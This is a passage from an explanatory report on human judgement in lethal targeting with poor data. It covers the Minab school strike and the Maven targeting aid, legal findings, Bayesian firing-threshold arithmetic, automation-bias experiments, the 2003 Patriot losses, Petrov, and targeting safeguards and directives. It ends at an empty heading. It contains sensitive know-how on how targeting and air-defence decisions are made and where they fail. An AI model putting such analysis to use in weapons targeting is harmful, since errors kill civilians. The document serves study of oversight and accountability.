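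The case for calling Minab an AI failure is weak so far, though critics of AI in war have good reason to be interested in it. The wrong classification was older than Maven's use at Central Command. Staff who prepared the list by hand would have drawn on the same database, and planners in 1999 bombed the wrong building using paper maps. Speed is a stronger complaint, because someone who spends minutes on a list rather than hours probably won't open a picture out of curiosity or remember something about the town. It is impossible to say how likely either would have been in this case with more time. Earlier reviewers apparently did look at the building, but that didn't prevent the strike.

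Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. That claim comes from a single unnamed source, with no figures for how many anomalies were real errors or how many errors the functions missed. The additions suggest that an automatic check was technically possible before February, and that nobody had asked or paid for one.

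### The dispute over whether the strike was lawful

Amnesty International blamed the United States in March and called the strike unlawful because American forces had not taken all feasible precautions. In September the UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, a failure that "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed "the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks", both in Minab and in a second strike the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

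American officials have mostly responded by repeating that the United States does not target civilians. This doesn't address the argument made by Amnesty or the mission, because neither needs to show that anyone meant to kill children. After the mission's report, White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that Iran was the only party in the conflict to have committed war crimes, and that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights". The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

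The critics have the better case on precautions, based on what is known. The school operated openly, the images were for sale, and an American analyst had noticed the change. Checking was clearly feasible over the years and probably feasible in the last days. A defender of the strike could say that the law judges each person by the information reasonably available at the time, and that a commander with a thousand targets must rely on the intelligence staff. That would be a fairly good defence if the record had looked sound, but the reported alerts weaken it a lot.

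The charge of a war crime is harder to assess. It depends largely on whether a particular commander knew this record was unreliable and approved the strike anyway, and lawyers disagree about whether such recklessness is enough. Calling the attack "indiscriminate" also needs some argument, because the term usually describes an attack that isn't aimed at a specific military target, and the planners believed they were aiming at one. The mission may hold that aiming at an unverified building amounts to the same thing. Nothing published suggests that the crew that launched the missiles committed a crime, as they had no means of knowing the record was unreliable.

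Iran calls the strike a war crime. On 24 November a court in Tehran held the first hearing in a civil case brought by victims' families seeking compensation from the US government. Báo Gia Lai reports that the Iranian government is also pursuing the case in the United States and four European countries. The Pentagon's report would be useful evidence in any of these proceedings, which may be another reason for its delay, though nobody has said so.

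### Records that people did correct

American intelligence agencies have sometimes corrected old targeting records by putting more people and time into the work. In the mid-2010s, some of the American targeting data for places such as Syria, where the United States had little experience of fighting, turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. Intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017, as relations with North Korea deteriorated, the agencies set out to update several thousand old targets there. They used satellites to take new, clear images, gathered other kinds of intelligence, and needed more than a year to update the critical targets, according to people who described the effort to Bloomberg.

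Unlike the reviewers in the Belgrade and Minab cases, these staff went back to the ground for new evidence instead of rereading the file, and they had the authority to change the official record when the evidence contradicted it. This made the extra time useful. Nobody has published a count of the errors they found, so it isn't known how well the method works. An updated record can also be out of date within a month if the building changes hands.

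Some targeting experts hoped for an automatic comparison with public maps, which would require fewer resources. The Pentagon introduced a similar project in June 2026. Such a comparison might have caught the error at Minab, since the building was openly used as a school. It would help less when a building's new use isn't visible from the street or marked on any map, and it would produce many false alarms in places where the maps are less accurate than the database.

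CNN's sources said that American analysts updating records of Iranian targets began with the mobile and more threatening ones and left fixed sites for later, which was a sensible order. They had not finished when the war began, and the record for the site in Minab was among those they hadn't reached.

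## What a human decision adds when the data are poor

A person who approves an attack can improve the decision by adding evidence that the sensor or the record lacks, or by using the existing evidence better. Simple arithmetic shows how much each helps. Evidence of how often people manage either comes from experiments and from the few well-documented cases in which a person supervised a machine that was wrong.

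### What one clue is worth

Suppose that 95% of attackers and 5% of harmless aircraft show a warning sign, such as flying straight at the ship without answering the radio. If one contact in 1,000 is hostile, a contact that shows the sign has only a 1.9% chance of being an attacker. Among 100,000 contacts, 95 of the 100 attackers would show the sign, but so would 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless aircraft. A captain who fired at every contact with the sign would hit about 53 harmless aircraft for each attacker.

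The general formula is Bayes' rule. To find the probability that a contact with the sign is an attacker, take the share of all contacts that are attackers with the sign, and divide it by the share of all contacts that show the sign. In symbols, with A for "attacker", S for "the sign appears" and a vertical bar for "given":

P(A | S) = P(S | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(S | A) × P(A) + P(S | not A) × P(not A)]

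P(A) is the prior, the probability of an attack before the sign appeared. The first case works out as 0.95 × 0.001 ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999), or 0.019. Other priors give very different answers:

| Share of contacts that are hostile | Chance of an attack once the sign appears |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

The evidence is equally strong in every row, since the sign always multiplies the odds of an attack by 19. Only the captain's expectation differs. When the data are thin, that expectation determines the conclusion. The captain forms it from intelligence warnings, briefings and recent events, so it can't be read off a screen.

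More evidence makes the prior less important. A second independent sign of the same quality would raise the probability for the contact in the first row to 27%, and a third would raise it to 87%. But the signs have to be independent, meaning that a harmless aircraft that shows one is no more likely than other harmless aircraft to show the next. An airline pilot who misses a radio call because he is on another frequency will miss the next call for the same reason, so ten unanswered calls may provide little more evidence than one.

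### When to fire and when to wait

A captain who knows the probability that a contact is an attacker still has to decide how high it must be before firing. If p is that probability, H is the harm of firing on an innocent contact, and L is the harm an attacker does if the captain holds fire, then the expected harm is (1 − p) × H from firing and p × L from holding fire. Firing therefore has the lower expected harm when p is above H/(H + L).

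If wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire are equally bad, the threshold for firing is a 50% chance that the contact is hostile. If a wrongful shot would kill 300 passengers, an attacker would kill 100 sailors, and every life counts the same, the threshold is 75%. A captain who has seen the single sign should then fire only if at least 14% of such contacts were hostile to begin with. So, given the same radar picture, a captain who expects 10% should hold fire and one who expects 20% should shoot.

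The formula does not specify how to value the lives. Someone who thinks killing strangers by mistake is worse than losing members of their own crew will set H higher. The law also requires an attacker to make feasible checks, whatever the formula's result. L depends on the ship's other defences. If a close-range gun would stop half of the attackers, L falls by half and the threshold rises from 75% to 86%. Better close-range defences therefore give captains more reason to hold fire at long range.

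A captain can also wait for more evidence. Suppose the chance of an attack is already 80%, with the same 300 passengers and 100 sailors at risk. Firing now would cause 60 deaths on average, and never firing would cause 80. If the captain waits for one more independent sign and fires only if it appears, the average drops to 7, with three deaths aboard harmless aircraft that happen to show the sign and four caused by attackers that don't. Some attackers may get through during the wait, but in this example waiting is still better unless more than about 70% of them do.

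These numbers are invented, and the last one would change a lot with different assumptions. Still, the risk from waiting is usually small early in an aircraft's approach and rises steeply towards the last moment when a missile could stop it. When the target is a building, the risk may stay near zero for days. Waiting doesn't help, though, if the next check can't change the decision, for instance because the operator would only reread the same file.

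### Three reviewers and one record

If three reviewers each catch 80% of errors, and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same error 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the time. In a list of 1,000 targets with 50 errors, they would probably find all 50.

Now suppose that 80% of the errors leave some trace in the file, and that every reviewer catches all of those and none of the others. Each reviewer still catches 80%, but the three together catch no more than one would alone, so ten of the 50 errors stay on the list. A force that checked each reviewer's score separately couldn't tell this arrangement from the first one.

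If a building's record is wrong and contains nothing to contradict the error, as with the embassy in Belgrade, every reviewer who relies on that record will miss it. A less careful reviewer who checks different evidence would be more useful than another reviewer of the same record. Someone who catches only half of the errors by looking at a new photograph would cut the remaining ten to about five.

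The same goes for an operator who confirms a machine's classification but sees only the machine's output.

### The Navy's research after 1988

The destruction of Iran Air 655 led the US Navy to start a research programme in 1990 called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which studied teams like those in a warship's combat information centre. Its researchers asked officers from Aegis ships about real incidents and found that the officers seldom listed their options and compared them. Mostly, they recognised a situation as a familiar type and did what usually worked. If some of the evidence didn't fit, they tried to think of a story that would explain it.

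Building a story to explain the evidence is often a good way to decide quickly, because an experienced officer's sense of what is typical serves as a prior. It goes wrong when officers use the story to explain away every piece of contrary evidence, or when they neglect the base rate, as officers did in the 1993 study that Heller cites.

The programme produced training and equipment aimed at these faults. Teams practised passing on information before anyone asked for it and reviewed their own mistakes after each exercise. Officers practised looking for evidence that didn't fit their first assessment. An experimental display showed a track's history and the evidence for and against its being a threat. Crews given this help generally did better in simulators.

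However, simulator exercises contain far more attackers than ordinary patrols do, because few exercises are designed to be uneventful. A crew that has met an attacker in half its exercises may come to expect attacks far too often in a peacetime shipping lane. The finding that Gettysburg's crew lacked "forceful backup" in 2024 also suggests that the lessons did not reach every ship.

### People who take advice from a machine

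Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert, as some staff apparently did before the strike on the school in Minab. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice that deserves trust.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn looked for both in an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by a few visible features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst. The adviser was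 said either to have "undergone extensive testing and training" or to be still going through it. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct, and participants could change their answers after seeing it.

People changed 23% of the answers on which they received advice, and did so more often when the picture was hard and when the adviser was said to be well tested. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

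Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice from an extensively tested adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how readily novices defer than of how much deferring harms a trained crew.

A follow-up in May 2025 gave the same task to people with more training, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On pictures clear enough for a person to check the answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the survey participants did so in 9.0%. In a statistical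 model of only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates are about 8% and 18%.

The cadets had also done better during practice, getting 77% of answers right against the public's 52%, but the gap in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for this. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Military education might explain this, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but academies also select their students, and the two groups took the test three years apart.

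The study's other main finding is less convincing. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that aversion was much more common than bias. But the cadets' total of 516 trials is about the number expected if it included every clear picture with AI advice, even when the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

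A study of military personnel also found aversion, according to the summary relayed in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In "Black Box Warfare", 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting aid. The researchers expected to test fears of automation bias but found strong aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the machine's recommendations reduced the aversion. Some of this reluctance may be sound judgement, because the firing threshold rises when a wrongful strike would do more harm, and a person should then demand better evidence before agreeing with the machine.

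### When the person can't check

A third group, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), got nearly the opposite result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They showed people eight images one after another, each for 0.65 seconds and each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then showed one image again without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online.

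When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second, even though it had told them that it could make mistakes. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54%, and from 65% to 41%. Even a version that communicated only through a text box changed most people's minds. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* found a similar effect in an older experiment with suspects on a screen. No one who judged unaided chose suspect C as the terrorist, but 35% did after hearing that an AI had chosen C.

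Holbrook's participants reasoned better than these figures suggest. On average they were about 55% sure of their first answers, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is 55% sure and thinks the robot is right four times out of five should change their answer when the robot disagrees. The participants overestimated the robot's reliability, and they had little chance to correct this because they never learned which answers were right.

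The cadets' results probably differ from these participants' largely because of what each group could check. The cadets' figures come from pictures that still showed the identifying features, so the cadets could compare the AI's advice with the aircraft. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol that had vanished. The comparison is inexact because the studies also differ in other ways, including who took part and how the researchers counted errors, but it is consistent with the arithmetic about reviewers. An operator with a bare track is closer to Holbrook's participants, so we can't assume that West Point's results would carry over.

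Highly accurate systems can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a system be right many times has good reason to trust it but little practice at noticing when it is wrong.

Advice can change what people value as well as what they believe. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 30 cadets (48%) changed their choice, at about the same rate for robot and human assistants. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those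 30 changed their choice again.

All the facts in that exercise were on the page, so the cadets weren't deferring to better information. In terms of the firing threshold, the advice changed H and L but did not change p. The experiment had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of the change in the cadets' answers may come from being asked again. Even so, a system that proposes targets could influence how much risk to civilians a commander accepts without making a factual error.

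### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot's computer classifies objects largely by how they fly, and soldiers supervise it. On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait when the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew therefore believed it was coming for them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile, and a Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

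In these cases, a person was supervising a machine that had misidentified its target. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. They quote a researcher who said that such a system, with poorly trained staff, is "de facto a fully automated system".

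Missing information made it hard for the Tornado's crew to prove who they were and for the battery's crew to doubt the label. The rarity of enemy missiles relative to friendly aircraft should have helped. The Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon in 2005, put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles in the campaign at about 4,000 to one. If the computer recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, it would still raise four false alarms for each real missile, and only 20% of its alarms would be right. A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time can therefore be wrong in most of its alarms, although this calculation is simplified because it ignores that missiles tend to come from a particular direction at a particular time.

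According to CSET's paper, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond. Critics said that training consisted of rote drills. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Its operators learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

Kahn and colleagues compare this with the Navy's use of Aegis, which has nearly the same functions. Both systems let a person identify tracks by hand or leave it to the computer, and both have semi-automatic and automatic firing modes. But the two services organise the work differently. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy manual warned that IFF equipment may well be faulty and told crews to send aircraft to look at a contact if they could.

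Under a harsher rule in the same manual, if time was short and no correct IFF reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Navy had given people more of the work, but because the lack of a correct reply settled the question, a person following this rule added no more judgement than a computer would.

CSET's paper concludes that either approach can fail, and gives the Patriots and the Vincennes as examples. The Vincennes fits less neatly than the paper suggests, because Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew failed to recognise this, but the crew ignored correct measurements rather than a correct identification.

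### Stanislav Petrov

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is the best-known example of a person who rightly doubted a machine. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. It later emerged that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

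Petrov had no better picture of the American missile fields than the computer did, but he had a different prior. He later explained that he had reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, which made a real attack very unlikely. He also knew that the system was new and didn't trust it, so he considered an error fairly likely. Ground radars showed nothing, though missiles would not have come within their range yet. By Bayes' rule, an attack that was very unlikely to begin with remains unlikely after an alarm from a system that may well be wrong.

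The consequences of a mistake were also unusual in his case. He didn't control any weapons and had to decide only what to report. If he dismissed a real attack, the radars would show the missiles some minutes later, and the Soviet leaders would have lost part of their time to respond. If he reported an attack that wasn't happening, he might have started a nuclear war. He therefore needed to be nearly certain before reporting an attack. The Patriot crew, by contrast, believed that a missile was about to hit them, and they could have died if they wrongly held their fire.

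Petrov's case doesn't show that people can generally be relied on to catch such errors. Much of the story comes from his own recollections, and he said that he hadn't been sure. An officer who reasoned the same way during a real attack with a few missiles would have dismissed it too. Expectations can just as easily mislead. The crew that fired on Iran Air 655 also judged an ambiguous contact by what they thought likely that day, and they expected an attack.

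Petrov's case shows that a human decision can add knowledge from outside the system. He understood how a nuclear war would probably begin and how far to trust a new satellite network. He would not have learned either from a better sensor. An operator who has had no chance to learn such things, or has only seconds to remember them, can't be expected to do what Petrov did.

### The decisions that nobody counts

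It is tempting to add up the known cases and ask whether people or machines have the worse record. The cases can't answer that, because most decisions leave no trace in them:

| | The contact was an attacker | The contact was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator fired** | Correct engagement, which forces may report but seldom publish with details | Wrongful shot, which usually leads to an inquiry if the victims are known |
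| **The operator held fire** | Missed attack, which people notice if it does damage | Correct restraint, which almost nobody records |

Calculating an error rate for wrongful shots requires knowing both how often crews fired on harmless aircraft and how often they correctly held fire. Suppose that crews with a certain system have shot down five harmless aircraft in forty years. The accident reports would be the same whether the crews had correctly held fire on 95 others that looked suspicious, an error rate of 5%, or on 49,995, an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

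Studying only accidents limits what anyone can say about their causes. Investigators found that stress, a wrong expectation or trust in the machine's label came before a wrongful shot, but the same things may have come before hundreds of correct decisions. To know whether trust in the machine makes errors more likely, investigators would also need to know how often operators trusted it and were right.

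A navy would have trouble filling in the table even if it wanted to. The wreck of an aircraft may be at the bottom of the sea, and a force that kills someone it believed was a fighter may record the person as a fighter even if that was wrong. A contact that flies on may never be identified, like the object the Gripen pilot let pass over Poland.

In a laboratory, researchers know what each contact really is, so they can measure both missed threats and false alarms. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes a simulated radar screen on which people use a decision tree to label moving objects hostile or not hostile. The researchers estimate, at four levels of workload, how often participants correctly recognise a hostile object and how often they wrongly label a harmless one hostile. They use these rates to decide which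 contacts the computer should refer to a person. A navy could use the method with its own crews, but it can't infer how a crew behaves under fire from the rates of volunteers who follow a decision tree in safety.

Records of real encounters would be better, and some would be easy to collect. A ship could log every time someone prepared to fire at an aircraft but didn't, and add the aircraft's identity later. Airliners would be easy to identify from flight records. American warships in the Gulf kept part of such a count in 1988, and investigators used it to establish that few of the ships' radio challenges had gone to airliners.

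## Whether control can be exercised before the moment of firing

A captain with 70 seconds to decide can't install a second radio, find out who uses a building or persuade an airport to stop departures. Other people could have done these things hours or years earlier. This is the main appeal of the view that people control a weapon throughout the process leading to an attack, with the person who fires making only the last of many decisions.

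### A target's path to the operator

In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, an article in the US Naval War College Review, Merel Ekelhof argues that understanding meaningful human control should begin with how armed forces choose and attack targets. NATO doctrine divides this work into six phases: a commander sets the aims; staff look for targets that serve them; planners compare weapons and estimate the harm to civilians; the commander approves targets and assigns forces; a unit plans and carries out the mission; and analysts assess the result. The operator is involved only in the fifth phase. By then, other people have settled what the target is, why it matters and how much danger to civilians is acceptable. A rule that covers only the operator therefore leaves out most of the people who could have found a mistake.

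This account fits attacks on buildings better than attacks on aircraft, because no one has gathered intelligence in advance on a radar contact that appeared a minute ago. For such a contact, the phases before firing produce instructions on what counts as a threat, who may order the crew to fire, and what the crew must do when it can't tell whether the contact is a threat.

Lena Trabucco, in her article for the Modern War Institute, goes back further, to the design of the weapon. She imagines a drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds, and requests its operators' permission to strike. It fires while they are still deliberating, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks that asking whether the operator had control is the wrong question, because a planner had earlier authorised the drone to strike in remote areas, and developers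 had set the limits on its behaviour. In her example, somebody must also have decided, presumably with more than 15 seconds to think, that the drone could fire if it received no answer.

Trabucco describes three stages at which people can exercise control. Developers decide how the weapon should react to things it wasn't built for. Planners decide whether to use it in a given place. Using it on the open sea or in a desert is less dangerous for civilians than using it in a city. Operators then supervise it, and earlier choices affect how well they can do so. For example, operators may respond differently to a display that gives a 95% probability that the target is an enemy than to one that stresses the 5% probability that it isn't.

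She doesn't claim that any one stage is enough, or that all three together amount to meaningful control, which she calls "a moving target". Her account is therefore more useful for deciding where to put safeguards than for judging whether a particular attack was under control.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives some evidence of how well the design stage works in practice. It describes a Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's guidelines, which are advisory. But four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to judge the rest by, and some were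 at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because some faults appear only in service, as Gettysburg's IFF fault did.

The Pentagon also wants this stage to take less time. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo of 28 September 2026 says that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapons. It doesn't change the rules on when crews may fire.

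### When many people share the decision

If control lies in the whole process, nobody may end up responsible for a mistake. The analyst wrote a record that was true at the time, the reviewer confirmed the coordinates, the commander relied on the staff, and the crew relied on the order. Each can blame someone else and may have a fair case. Lawyers and philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Dividing the work can also make mistakes more likely, because a reviewer who knows that four others will check the file has less reason to check it carefully.

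One reply is that each person's responsibility doesn't shrink as more people share it. Two people who could each have stopped an attack can both be fully to blame for letting it happen. Trabucco adds that involving many people creates many chances to exercise judgement.

The reply seems right in principle, but it works only if each person has a definite job. An instruction that "the staff will keep records current" doesn't assign the work to anyone. If a named analyst must confirm by a certain date what a building is for, and no commander may approve the target until the analyst has done so, it is clear afterwards who failed. Responsibility is harder to assign when the failure falls between jobs. In the Minab case, there was no way to get the analyst's note into the official database, and no individual reviewer was responsible for creating one. Responsibility for such a gap belongs to whoever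 designed the process or knew about the gap and left it. A criminal court would have difficulty with such a charge, but a ministry can dismiss people for it.

### Safeguards for aircraft

Closing airspace deals with missing information indirectly, by reducing the number of harmless contacts. The crew still learns nothing new about any contact. In the earlier example of 100,000 contacts, 95 attackers and 4,995 harmless aircraft showed a warning sign. If a closure keeps away 99% of the harmless aircraft, a crew that fires at every contact with the sign will hit about 50 of them instead of 4,995. But the few that stray in are in more danger than before, because the crew has a much better reason to fire. A contact with the sign now has a 66% chance of being an attacker, up from 1.9%.

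Closing airspace to civilian flights doesn't let any attackers through. But it forces airlines to cancel flights and, when a government is planning an attack, gives the public a hint that something is about to happen. It also takes time to work, since an airliner 500 km inside the closed area needs about 35 minutes to leave it. Iran had a little over four hours to close its airspace between its missile launch and the loss of Flight PS752. A partial closure can completely fail to protect airliners. Ukraine closed the airspace over the fighting up to 32,000 feet three days before Flight MH17 was shot down at 33,000 feet, well within reach of a Buk missile. A warship in international waters can't close the airspace.

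Giving missile crews civil air traffic data addresses cases where someone on their own side has information but hasn't passed it on. Checking the data takes almost no time if each flight's name appears next to its track, and perhaps half a minute if the operator has to search a second screen. The data can also let attackers through. If one attacker in 20 can pass for a scheduled flight, and the crew never fires at scheduled flights, 5% of attackers will get through. The crew may also treat any aircraft missing from the data as hostile, even though it could be a small private aircraft or a flight with a broken transponder.

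An order to hold fire when the link to command fails also concerns information that others hold. It doesn't deliver the information, but it stops the weapon until somebody can. Western air defences already have standard levels for this:

- Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it hasn't identified as friendly.
- Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile.
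- Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

A force could tell its crews to switch to "tight" or "hold" whenever they lose contact. If the link is down 2% of the time for ordinary reasons, and attacks come at random, this affects only about 2% of attackers. But an enemy who learns of the order will jam the link just before a raid, and the battery might then fail to stop any of the attackers. A second link that fails independently would cut the time without contact to 0.04%, although jamming or heavy traffic could block both. A narrower order might let a crew without contact fire at anything that flies in a way no airliner can, such as an object close to the ground at 500 knots, but a slow attack drone would still get through.

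Iran says its crews were already under orders not to fire without approval, and that the operator who shot down Flight PS752 disobeyed them. A launcher that needs a code from headquarters to fire would enforce such an order, but it would also leave the crew unable to defend itself when the link is down.

### Safeguards for buildings

An expiry date on a target record guards against information that was once right but has become wrong. Suppose that 1% of listed buildings change their use each year. (All the figures for buildings here are invented.) Of 1,000 records that nobody has checked for ten years, about 96 will be wrong. If every record expires after two years, at most 20 will be wrong. Rechecking 10,000 records every two years, at two hours each, would take 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time analysts.

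The date a target record was last checked is of little use unless an old date blocks the strike. Before the Minab strike, commanders could override the warnings that CNN described, and reportedly did. A force could still allow exceptions for sites that pose an immediate danger, if the commander signs for each one and gives a reason. Without exceptions, an enemy launcher might fire while its record waited for a recheck. The analyst must also recheck who uses the building, because confirming only the coordinates would give a false record a new date and make it look more reliable.

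Linking databases helps when one office has information that another needs, but building the link can take years, and somebody then has to read what comes through it. Reading twenty remarks on each of 1,000 targets, at one minute per remark, would take more than 330 hours. Links can also spread mistakes, because a copied error looks like confirmation, as it did before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Each entry should therefore include its origin, so that a reviewer can tell a second source from a copy.

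Software that flags contradictory intelligence can catch wrong records, and also evidence that people have misread. If it examines a list of 1,000 targets with 20 wrong records, and flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the sound ones, it produces 16 useful flags and 49 false alarms. If each flag takes one analyst two hours, ten analysts would finish in about 13 hours. Four wrong records would remain among the 935 without a flag. That is a large improvement, as long as nobody treats the absence of a flag as proof that a record is right. The software can't flag an error that is consistent with everything it reads.

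Independent reviewers can catch a misreading, and they can catch a false record if they gather new evidence. They also need a superior who isn't trying to produce a longer target list. Twenty reviewers working ten-hour days would need five days to spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets. That time is much easier to find in the months before a planned campaign than after it has begun. For a rocket launcher on a truck, an hour's review will often mean losing the target, and the rockets may kill people in the meantime. So it makes sense to concentrate long reviews on fixed sites, where most of the work can be done before it becomes urgent.

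### The civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon had set up a programme, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, to do some of this work. Its 2022 plan treated misidentification as a separate problem from collateral damage and called for measures to challenge the assumptions behind a target. Straight Arrow News, relaying ProPublica, reports that the programme was meant to improve planning before attacks and assess civilian harm afterwards. About 200 people once worked on it, roughly 30 of them at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

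Former staff told ProPublica that the administration had eliminated around 90% of the mission, which would leave about 20 people if the figure refers to staff. Most commands kept no more than one adviser. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and officials later refilled a few posts to help with the war against Iran. ProPublica reported that a memo from the command listed 16 specialists, so the two counts may cover different groups.

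Nobody has published a measure of the effect of the cuts, and the Minab case doesn't provide one, because it is unclear whether the specialists would have noticed the school. Comparing civilian deaths before and after the cuts wouldn't show their effect either, because the programme was fully active for only a few years and the campaign against Iran was much larger than the operations the programme had worked on. The loss of capacity is easier to calculate. If each target takes an hour, ten people working ten-hour days need ten days for 1,000 targets, and one person needs 100 days.

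The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 has new content on reducing civilian harm, which a Joint Staff spokesperson called a key update, according to NDTV. It isn't clear who would carry it out. The same doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", though the Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If operators move from starting attacks to monitoring them, checks before the attack will matter more than they do now.

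### The American directive

The White House set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for updating the directive on autonomous weapons, with a review due every year after that. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article published in the Washington Examiner that week, still treated the update as unfinished. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued an update since, so the January 2023 version is the best guide to the rules in December 2026.

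Much of the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, concerns control before firing. Weapons must undergo realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. They must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or obtain more input from the operator. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive waives this approval for weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks while a person supervises them. The Phalanx gun does this job. Patriot can also do it in automatic mode, so the waiver includes the kind of system that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

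The directive probably covers many weapons that a person fires on poor data. Its rules extend to semi-autonomous weapons, and DefenseScoop (2023) includes homing missiles that need no guidance after launch among its examples. A captain who fires such a missile at a misidentified track must therefore act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. But the directive sets no minimum for what the captain must know about the track. Human Rights Watch pointed out that neither version of the directive makes clear who decides what level of judgement is appropriate. The directive doesn't cover unguided shells, bombs that an operator steers by laser, or systems that aren't weapons.

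That last exclusion matters most for buildings. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the rules treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The tests and the demand for auditable data sources could then apply to that software. This might have led someone to ask how old the records were, though the proposal covers the software and not the records themselves.

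Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defense bill would require the Pentagon to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment". A defense secretary could then no longer drop the phrase, but the quoted wording doesn't say what an operator has to know. Senator Gallego's letter to Hegseth (2026) raises concerns about a rewrite that would cut testing or curtail operators' ability to exercise judgment.

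### The talks in Geneva

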